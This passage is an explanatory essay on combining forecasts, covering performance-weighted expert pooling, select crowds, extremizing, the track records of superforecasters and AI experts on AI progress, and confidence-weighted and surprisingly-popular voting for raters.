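Much of the gain in accuracy comes from combining experts' whole distributions rather than from weighting the experts. In one food-safety study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but combining their whole distributions and then taking the median gave a figure close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the middle estimates produced errors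 46% larger than combining the distributions equally, and 65% larger than combining them with performance weights. Errors were therefore only about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights, and even that overstates the benefit of performance weights, because they were set using the same questions.

Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that when experts give single numbers, a few of their errors are so large that the average may never stabilize, and adding experts makes it worse however they are weighted. Forecasts of yes-or-no events are less exposed to this problem because nobody can give a probability above 100%.

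### A few good forecasters, or everybody?

When exact weights are hard to estimate, a project can use track records only to choose whose judgments to include. In 2014 Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed the "select crowd", which is formed by ranking people by recent accuracy and averaging the judgments of the top few, such as the top five. Everyone in the group counts equally, so one person's lucky streak can't determine the result, whereas it could if the project followed only its best forecaster. Across 90 data sets, select crowds did slightly better than whole crowds.

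The result was different on Metaculus, which has far bigger crowds. An employee of the site took 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each and ranked the forecasters by the reputation score they had before each question opened. The employee then compared the median forecast of the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 with the medians of everyone else and of the full crowd. All three medians were weighted toward recent forecasts.

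The best five forecasters did worse than the rest. Select groups of 20 or more reliably beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but lost to them on questions with more forecasters. The select groups almost never beat the full crowd. Even removing the people with the lowest reputations made the crowd slightly worse, perhaps because newcomers start with a low score and were removed along with the bad forecasters.

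The record may still have been useful. The reputation score partly rewards taking part, so it measures skill only roughly. A large crowd also updates its forecasts more often, while a group of five may leave an old forecast standing for weeks. The site had another formula that usually beat everything else in the comparison. It keeps the whole crowd, gives better forecasters more weight, and pushes the result away from 50%. The comparison does not separate the effects of these features, but it suggests that a project with a large crowd should use the record to adjust people's influence and be slow to exclude anyone.

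AI forecasters behaved differently. In a tournament from January to April 2026, Metaculus ranked 173 bots by their results on one set of questions, then combined the top bots into teams of various sizes and compared them with ten professional human forecasters on 99 other questions. A score of zero means matching the professionals, and a negative score means doing worse. The top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten all scored around −2, but the results were too noisy to show which size was best. Beyond ten members, scores fell as teams grew, then levelled off at around 50 members.

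Metaculus's explanation is that the lower-ranked bots were less skilled. They may also have repeated one another's mistakes. Metaculus ran 65 bots on the same prompt with different models or search tools, and the ten highest-ranked outside bots in its survey all used recent versions of GPT-5. A large team also couldn't benefit from fresher forecasts, because all the bots had to answer within the same 90 minutes.

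### Credit for what a person adds

An accurate forecaster who says the same as everyone else adds little to a crowd. David Budescu and Eva Chen's contribution weights, published in 2015, are therefore based on how much each person improves the crowd's average forecast. The method scores that average on each past question with and without the person, and the mean difference is the person's contribution. People who made the crowd worse get a weight of zero, and the others are weighted either equally or in proportion to their contributions.

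In the example below, Dina and Emil read the same newsletter and always agree, while Femi uses other sources. Only one of the two events happened.

| | Forecast for the event that happened | Forecast for the event that did not | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 90% | 60% | 0.185 |
| Emil | 90% | 60% | 0.185 |
| Femi | 40% | 20% | 0.200 |
| All three, averaged | 73% | 47% | 0.144 |
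| Without Femi | 90% | 60% | 0.185 |
| Without Dina | 65% | 40% | 0.141 |

Femi has the worst score but makes the largest contribution, because the group does much worse without her. Dina's and Emil's contributions are slightly negative, since each only repeats the other. But applied strictly, the rule would drop both Dina and Emil and leave only Femi, whose score of 0.200 is worse than the 0.144 from the plain average of all three. This is less likely to happen in a bigger crowd.

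Su and colleagues tested contribution weights on the leading teams' forecasts from a 2020 competition to predict Walmart's sales and on a long-running survey of American economic forecasters. Combining fifteen teams' sales forecasts with contribution weights gave an error of 0.348, barely better than the 0.351 for the simple average. With five teams, contribution weights did worse, at 0.359 against 0.348. In the survey, they did slightly worse than the simple average on growth and inflation and much worse on unemployment. Their error for the current quarter's change in the unemployment rate was 2.62, against 0.81 for the simple average.

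### The Good Judgment Project and extremizing

The most famous success in using track records came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, won. The project selected a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 volunteers based on their results. Colson and Cooke observe that this amounts to giving 98% of the participants a weight of zero. The project also trained forecasters and had some of them work in teams, so we cannot tell from its win how much selection alone contributed.

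For its wider crowd, the project gave more weight to people with better records and then extremized the result, which means pushing it away from 50%. A common formula turns the combined probability *p* into

$$p^* = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where *a* is a number above 1. If *a* is 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%, one of 30% becomes 16%, and one of 50% stays where it is.

A good reason to extremize is that forecasters may hold different evidence. Suppose an event starts out at even odds, and three forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that raises its probability to 70%. Their average is 70%, but somebody who had seen all three pieces would multiply the starting odds by 7/3 three times and arrive at about 93%. The formula gives the same answer when *a* is 3. Random error is another reason to extremize. A forecaster who ought to say 98% can be too low by many points but too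 high by only two, so averages tend to drift towards 50%.

But if the three forecasters have all read the same article, 70% is the right answer, and extremizing it to 93% would raise the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26. The right value of *a* depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and a project has to estimate *a* from past questions, as it does the weights.

### Combining the record with today's forecasts

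Su and colleagues' own method, published in February 2026, is a compromise between a person's record and how far their current forecast lies from everybody else's. In its simplest version, it chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i^2 (x_i - \bar{x})^2 + \lambda \sum_i (w_i - s_i)^2$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a person's forecast, *x̄* is the simple average, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the weight that the person's record alone would justify. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The first sum reduces the weight of people whose forecasts are far from the average. The second keeps the weights closer to those justified by the record, more strongly when λ is large. Statisticians call this regularization, and it keeps a few odd results from changing the weights too much. The researchers set λ to whatever value would have worked best in the recent past.

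In both the Walmart data and the economic survey, the method's average errors were about 3% to 6% lower than those of the simple average. In the Walmart data, picking the team with the best record for each series gave errors 13% larger than averaging all fifteen teams. In the economic survey, every method that relied only on records did worse than the simple average on growth and inflation. Su and colleagues suspect this is because forecasters keep joining and leaving the survey.

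So far, the method can combine only estimates of quantities, not probabilities of yes-or-no events. It also penalises anyone who disagrees with the crowd, including someone who has noticed something the others missed.

### What makes a record worth using

It can take many yes-or-no questions to identify the better forecaster. Suppose Priya and Joel forecast a long series of events that each have a 70% chance of happening. Priya always says 70% and Joel always says 60%. Priya is better, but after 25 questions she has the better Brier score only about two thirds of the time. It takes about 230 questions for that to reach 95%. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, warn that event probabilities need far more seed questions than quantities do, and that the evidence for performance weights comes from quantities. A project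 that used the classical model for yes-or-no questions about AI, with ten or so seed questions, would go well beyond that evidence.

Weights can be unstable even when experts estimate quantities. In a study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recomputed the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

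When forecasters have no long track record, a project can look for other signs of skill. Hanea and colleagues weighted people by factors such as the reasoning they offered and their willingness to change their minds. Most of these weighting rules were more accurate than the simple average and the median, although most differed little from one another in accuracy.

A record also has to come from similar questions. A forecaster who did well on elections may have no special insight into the supply of computer chips. The classical model therefore takes its seed questions from the experts' own field. But a project consults experts because it lacks the answers to its real questions, and those answers seldom become known later, so nobody can usually check whether skill on the seed questions carries over.

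The best experts may only have been lucky. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each of their 49 panels, so that every imaginary expert got a random mixture of real experts' answers, and repeated this 1,000 times per panel. If differences between experts were just noise, a real panel's average accuracy score should exceed 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The differences are therefore real in most panels, though the researchers estimate that the experts may be interchangeable in about a fifth of them. The test cannot distinguish a skilled expert from one having a good day, which would improve all of that person's answers. A project needs records covering months or years to tell the two apart.

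Even a long and relevant record has limited value if forecasters make the same mistakes. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, the squared error of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the squared error to 55% of one person's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 50.5%. Reweighting forecasters who are equally good and equally correlated cannot reduce it further.

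In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) study how much worse a rule for combining two experts' forecasts can do than an ideal forecaster who sees all the evidence and knows how it arose. If the experts' evidence is independent once the underlying situation is fixed, the expected squared error of a rule based on adding log-odds is at most 0.0255 above the ideal forecaster's. If their evidence can be related in any way, no rule can guarantee an excess below 0.25, the same worst case as ignoring both experts and always answering 50%.

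In an extreme case, two experts each see the result of a different coin toss, and the event will happen only if the coins match. Each expert correctly says 50%, and each could have a perfectly calibrated record. Together they have enough information to know the answer, but any weighted average of their forecasts is still 50%. To work out the answer, they would have to tell each other what they saw.

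## Whose forecasts about AI have been right?

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly in geopolitical tournaments, so their AI forecasts test whether a good general record carries over to a new subject. On AI progress since 2022, an office planning for the next generation of models would have made a mistake by relying on that record and giving superforecasters more weight than the people who build or study AI models. The mistake would have been fairly small, because the experts were wrong in the same direction.

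### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) explains that the institute wanted both groups because the experts knew the subjects and the superforecasters had been accurate over short periods. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that made other people more accurate. It took the median of each group's forecasts, so everyone in a group counted equally.

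After months of argument, the groups still disagreed widely about the worst outcomes. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%.

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also included questions about the near future. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Four of these were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

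| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
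| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

Giving the superforecasters more weight would have made these forecasts worse, and they would still have been poor if the experts had counted for more. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A weighted mean always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts it combines, so no choice of weights can correct an error that both groups share.

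The experts' lead also disappears outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more from new technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture.

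Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, but neither, taken individually, beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

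### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys the same people for years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team chose 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, looking for highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at policy institutions. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters recruited through Good Judgment, the company that keeps the official list of superforecasters.

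The people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it, so the researchers adjust the experts' weights with a method called raking. If women made up 30% of the people invited but 20% of those who took part, each woman's weight would rise by half. The researchers repeat this for age, experience, continent, employment at a top AI lab and several other traits until the panel resembles the people they set out to survey. They also give each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight, then report the weighted median.

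Raking is a good way to find out what experts as a whole believe, but none of these weights depends on accuracy, so experts who are usually right get no extra influence. In practice, raking hardly changed the results.

In the first three waves of the survey, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they did not, the experts tended to expect more progress. The four professions barely differed. The public expected less progress: the median member of the public thought AI would score 50% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the median expert thought it would score 75%.

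In a survey in late 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

In Wave 5, which it published on 23 February 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. This institute project compares AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute's blog summary called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

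Good Judgment objected to that description in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). According to the full report, many respondents expected an early win for AI because of how the test works, but the blog post left this out. The human baseline dates from 2024, many questions reward fast access to data, and developers enter so many systems that one could come out ahead by luck. A superforecaster could therefore predict an early date and still think the result would mean little.

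Good Judgment is right that these are two separate beliefs. It also sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has a commercial reason to play down any sign that a machine can do the job. Its complaint does not change the fact that superforecasters gave the earliest dates of the three groups.

They also came closest. In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions taken from prediction sites. Good Judgment had stressed the superforecasters' large lead on those questions a few months before. The comparison still relies on the 2024 baseline, but a live contest gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus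 beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck.

### Todd's ranking

The widest comparison so far is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which reviews 18 months of forecasts, including those of Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

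In the starkest example, Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Revenue was another surprise. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had reached 100 billion by July. Only a very large downward correction to the companies' figures would mean the forecast wasn't too low. Todd puts Anthropic alone at around 65 billion in September, so the two would reach 90 billion if OpenAI had only 25 billion, and about 115 billion if it had 50 billion. Todd's own forecast of 225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

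Todd's verdict on company leaders is more favorable than the evidence behind it supports. Todd suggests that developments they predicted would happen within six months took between six and 18 months, so some took three times as long as predicted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that have been settled, four of which failed. The failures include a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and one by Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims, so its failure rate does not apply to everything these people say. Todd's ranking is informal and does not score the groups on a common set of questions.

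A survey that asked everyone the same questions gives less reason to trust enthusiasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The half who thought machines would do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030 scored no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it to take longer.

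### Many questions, one trend

Most of the misses in Todd's account have the same cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so the same wrong assumption led to errors in both the mathematics and programming forecasts. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability.

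This makes a record on AI much shorter than it looks. Suppose two forecasters answer *n* questions, and the gap between their scores on any one question has a correlation of ρ with the gap on any other. The number of independent questions that would give the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions provide as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand provide as much as just under 2. In the earlier example, it took about 230 independent questions to show with 95% confidence that Priya was a better forecaster than Joel, so no number of benchmark questions would be enough at this correlation.

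If the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the table, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflected the same surprise, the evidence would favour them by only about 3 to 1. The second figure is probably nearer the truth, and the result on hydrogen prices counts against the experts.

A period of fast progress also makes people who habitually predict fast progress look like better forecasters than they are, but even they can overshoot. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an exceptionally rapid rise to superhuman AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's own authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. However, the scenario underestimated revenue,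 predicting 38 billion dollars a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had around 65 billion.

A useful record therefore needs questions about more than benchmarks. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and scoring only their benchmark forecasts would leave that out.

### Forecasters with something to sell

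The company leaders who came closest in Todd's ranking also have the most money at stake in what people believe about AI. Predictions of rapid progress help them attract investors, staff and customers. If a chief executive would make the same prediction whatever they privately thought, the prediction is no evidence of progress, even if it comes true. We could tell insight from salesmanship in their record only if progress slowed and they had predicted the slowdown.

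Company leaders are also well placed to forecast accurately, because they see models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones. A planner can use that knowledge without giving the leaders' forecasts extra weight, by asking companies for test results and spending plans and letting people with less to gain draw the conclusions.

Working in the industry may not distort forecasts much by itself. In LEAP, which ties some rewards to accuracy, industry experts gave forecasts close to those of economists and policy researchers. Chief executives speaking in public have different incentives. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave few people to ask. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long supported work on the dangers of AI, funded Murphy and colleagues, and Good Judgment supplies superforecasters whose performance affects its sales. It makes more sense to have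 someone other than the forecasters choose the questions and score the answers.

### What a record cannot tell us about extinction

So far, short-term accuracy in the tournament has not shown whose views on long-term risk to trust, though the designers hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

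Waiting until 2100 won't help much in judging these forecasts, because survival would barely distinguish them and extinction would leave nobody to compare them. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave AI a 0.38% chance of ending it will have assigned 99.62% to the outcome, and one who said 3% will have assigned 97%. That favours the first forecaster by odds of only 1.03 to 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute later had 22 people who disagreed about AI look together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. People can learn more about the long run from one good question of this kind than from dozens of resolved questions on other subjects.

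Until those questions resolve, a planner who wants one number has to combine 20% with 0.12%. Even if the two groups count equally, the result differs by a factor of about six depending on the method. The ordinary average is about 10%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, as the formula for weighting people by skill would suggest, gives 1.7%.

For some long-run questions, the outcome depends on who is on the panel. LEAP asks when more than half of its panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly an affordable system that does nearly all desk work better than nine in ten professionals. In spring 2026, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. A panel with more sceptics could reach that majority later, even if the technology were the same.

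### Superforecasters, experts or everyone equally?

The case for relying on superforecasters is stronger than Todd's ranking suggests. They have stayed accurate over years of questions on other subjects, and in the 2022 tournament they matched the experts overall. They have also changed their minds about AI. LEAP panelists rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 moved from 7.50 to 7.89 on average, while experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts expect. Weighting superforecasters by their 2022 AI forecasts would penalise them for a view they no longer hold.

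Experts assigned two and a half times as much probability to the AI results of the early 2020s. They are also better placed to notice a new training method or a chip shortage that could change the trend. But "expert" is a broad category. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

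Averaging many people's forecasts has improved accuracy more than choosing between groups of forecasters, which seems to favor equal weights. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That improvement was more than five times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups.

The planner still has to decide whether to give equal weight to each person or to each group. LEAP has at least five times as many experts as superforecasters, so a median of everyone would mostly reflect the experts. For the date when AI would overtake superforecasters, that median would stay close to the experts' forecast of 2030, whereas weighting the two groups equally would give 2029.

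A simple trend line did better than either. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the institute reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model in its sample, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and estimated that AI was improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend had AI matching superforecasters in late 2026, which was closer to what happened than any group's median forecast. In the 2022 tournament, even the combined forecasts did not beat trend extrapolation. A planner could reasonably include a trend line alongside the panel's forecasts, but someone must choose which period to fit it to. In early 2025, a line fitted to the years before 2024 would have predicted much slower progress than one fitted to the months since.

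## Should a confident judgment count for more?

Weighting people by track record usually gives each person the same weight on every question in a subject, but their knowledge varies from question to question. A rater who checks legal answers may know French tenancy law well and Polish tenancy law hardly at all. She usually knows which one she knows well, so a project can learn something by asking how sure she is.

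Say three raters are checking which of two answers, A or B, gives the right deadline for a tax return. Two of them vaguely remember the date in A and are 55% sure of it. The third filed the same return last month and is 95% sure of B. A majority vote picks A. But the two who lean towards A still give B a 45% chance, so the average probability for B is

$$\frac{45\% + 45\% + 95\%}{3} \approx 62\%$$

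and B wins. If the raters' evidence is independent and the two dates were equally likely at the start, multiplying the odds puts B at about 93%.

Both calculations assume that the third rater is right 95% of the time when she says 95%. If she is right only 55% of the time, her judgment is worth no more than anyone else's, and A is the better choice.

### Sharing confidence in pairs

The best-known experiments on shared confidence tested eyesight. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two displays of six striped patches, each for less than a tenth of a second. One patch in one of the displays had slightly more contrast than the rest, and each person decided alone which display it was in. If the partners disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer.

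Among 15 pairs with similar eyesight, the joint answers were more accurate than those of the better partner. Another 14 pairs could tell each other only what they had chosen. Their joint answers were no more accurate than the better partner's, even though they learned the right answer after every trial and could work out who was better. A further 11 pairs talked freely but never learned the right answers, and they were still more accurate than their better partner. This last result is encouraging for AI evaluation, where a project often has no answer key.

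The results fit a model in which partners add up their confidence. If *s* is a person's sensitivity, meaning how well they detect faint differences, the pair's sensitivity is

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two equally good partners are 41% more sensitive together than either is alone. But if one partner has less than about 41% of the other's sensitivity, the pair does worse than the better partner would alone. The researchers tested this by secretly adding visual noise to one partner's display. When the gap was that wide, the pair usually did worse than the better partner.

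Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, suggest that a person's confidence mixes the strength of an impression with the reliability of that person's impressions, and that a partner cannot separate the two. Someone with poor eyesight can therefore sound as sure as someone with good eyesight. In their model, a pair can correct for this by multiplying each person's confidence by their sensitivity before adding. For partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, plain adding gives the pair a sensitivity of 0.92, worse than the better partner alone, while the corrected sum gives 1.04. Confidence is therefore most useful when a project also knows something about each person's accuracy.

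Raters are unlikely to make this correction themselves. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures* (2015), Mahmoodi and colleagues report experiments in Denmark, Iran and China in which partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight however much their abilities differed, even when they knew how large the gap was or could earn money for accuracy. The weaker partners listened too little and the stronger ones too much. According to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight*, all the participants were men, and they completed 256 trials, with a running tally of each partner's accuracy in one version. A project that uses unequal weights should collect raters' judgments separately and apply the weights when combining them.

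### Confidence follows the crowd

Choosing the more confident person's answer can improve accuracy even when the people never meet. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had 38 people do the same contrast task alone and say how sure they were of each answer. Koriat then matched them into 19 pairs of similar accuracy and took the surer partner's answer each time. This method was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better partner in each pair. Taking the surest of three people's answers raised accuracy to 71.9%. The gains are small, but the method beat the better partner in 18 of the 19 pairs.

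Koriat also reanalysed experiments on judging lengths and areas that deliberately included questions most people get wrong. On the questions most people got right, following the more confident partner raised accuracy from the better partner's 82.5% to 85.9%. On the questions most people got wrong, it lowered accuracy from 26.6% to 19.9%, and following the less confident partner would have given 31.9%.

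Questions about capital cities show the same pattern. If two people disagree about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, the surer one is probably right, but if they disagree about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney, the surer one is probably wrong. Koriat explains this by proposing that people draw on much the same stock of memories and impressions. Each person samples a few of these and feels sure if the sampled ones all point to the same answer. Confidence therefore reflects how many other people would give that answer, and it is a guide to the truth only when most people are right. Koriat calls this the amplification hypothesis in a follow-up, *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015).

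On ordinary questions, most people are right more often than not, so giving confident judgments more weight is sensible for someone who cannot tell easy questions from deceptive ones. But a project that tests whether chatbots repeat popular misconceptions deliberately uses deceptive questions, and should expect weighting by confidence to make its results worse. The rater who filed the tax return is also less typical than she seems, because people who are right against the majority often have doubts.

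### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) present a method for finding the correct answer when only a minority gives it. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outnumbered. Because both groups predict many yes votes, the actual number falls short of the prediction, which makes the correct answer, "no", surprisingly popular.

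Weighting answers by confidence can fail here even if everyone is honest and reasons perfectly. Prelec and colleagues prove this by comparing idealised versions of the Philadelphia question and a question the majority gets right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The table is derived from their figures.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
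| How sure the yes voters are | 67% | 67% |
| How sure the no voters are | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes that yes voters expect | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters expect | 71% | 25% |
| Yes votes expected on average | 81% | 42% |
| **Surprisingly popular answer** | **No** | **Yes** |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence, and differ only in the predictions. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must therefore give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong. Averaging everyone's probabilities, for example, gives exactly 50% for both.

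The predictions help because people in the model know how the vote would go in either case. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% would say yes, and if it were not, 67% would. They don't know which case is true, so they all predict a figure in between. The actual vote of 67% is below all of their predictions, so the answer is no.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which they also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than picking the answer with the highest average confidence, though that difference could be due to chance.

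The artworks show how shared knowledge can mislead a majority. Professionals know that most pieces are cheap, so each hesitates to call one expensive. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. In the same way, raters who know that most chatbot answers are harmless might outvote the few who spot a dangerous one.

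The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. On 81% of the general-knowledge questions, participants on average predicted a nearly even split, so the rule had few chances to overturn a majority. These participants came from Mechanical Turk, where many RLHF projects have also found raters. A project that hires raters there should test the rule before relying on it.

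The method is harder to use with rankings because five AI models can finish in 120 different orders, and nobody can predict what share of raters will choose each order. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) proposes asking each person to predict just one option or one ranking.

The rule also makes sense only for questions of fact. If 45% of people want a chatbot to make jokes and everyone expected 30%, joking is surprisingly popular, but the other 55% still do not want it.

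### One person's 90% is another's 70%

Even honest people use confidence scales differently. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* cites numerous studies in which the same words or numbers stood for very different degrees of uncertainty. Koriat dealt with this by standardising each person's ratings. In its simplest form, the method turns a rating *c* into

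$$z = \frac{c - \text{the person's average rating}}{\text{the person's standard deviation}}$$

Nadia's confidence ratings average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and Yusuf's average 65% with a standard deviation of 10. They disagree about an answer, and Nadia says she is 90% sure while Yusuf says he is 80% sure. Nadia's rating is higher, but it equals her average, so her *z* is 0. Yusuf's rating is 15 points above his average, so his *z* is 1.5 and his answer is chosen.

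Standardising assumes that Nadia and Yusuf should be equally confident on average. The assumption did little harm in Koriat's contrast experiment, where the partners were about equally accurate and the raw ratings gave the same pattern as the standardised ones. But if Nadia is a doctor judging medical answers, she may be surer than Yusuf because she knows more, and standardising removes that information. It also needs many ratings from each person, so it can't be used for someone who casts only two votes on Arena.

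A better correction uses questions with known answers. If Nadia is right on 70% of those questions when she says she is 90% sure, the project can count her 90% as 70%. This requires a fairly long track record, because the project needs enough answers at each level of confidence.

Raters who can see each other's confidence may also stop reporting how confident they really are. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes research on "confidence matching", in which partners align their stated confidence to negotiate influence. If a strong rater and a weak one both report 80%, weighting by confidence gives them equal influence, so a project should ask for confidence before raters see anyone else's.

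### What scoring rules can repair

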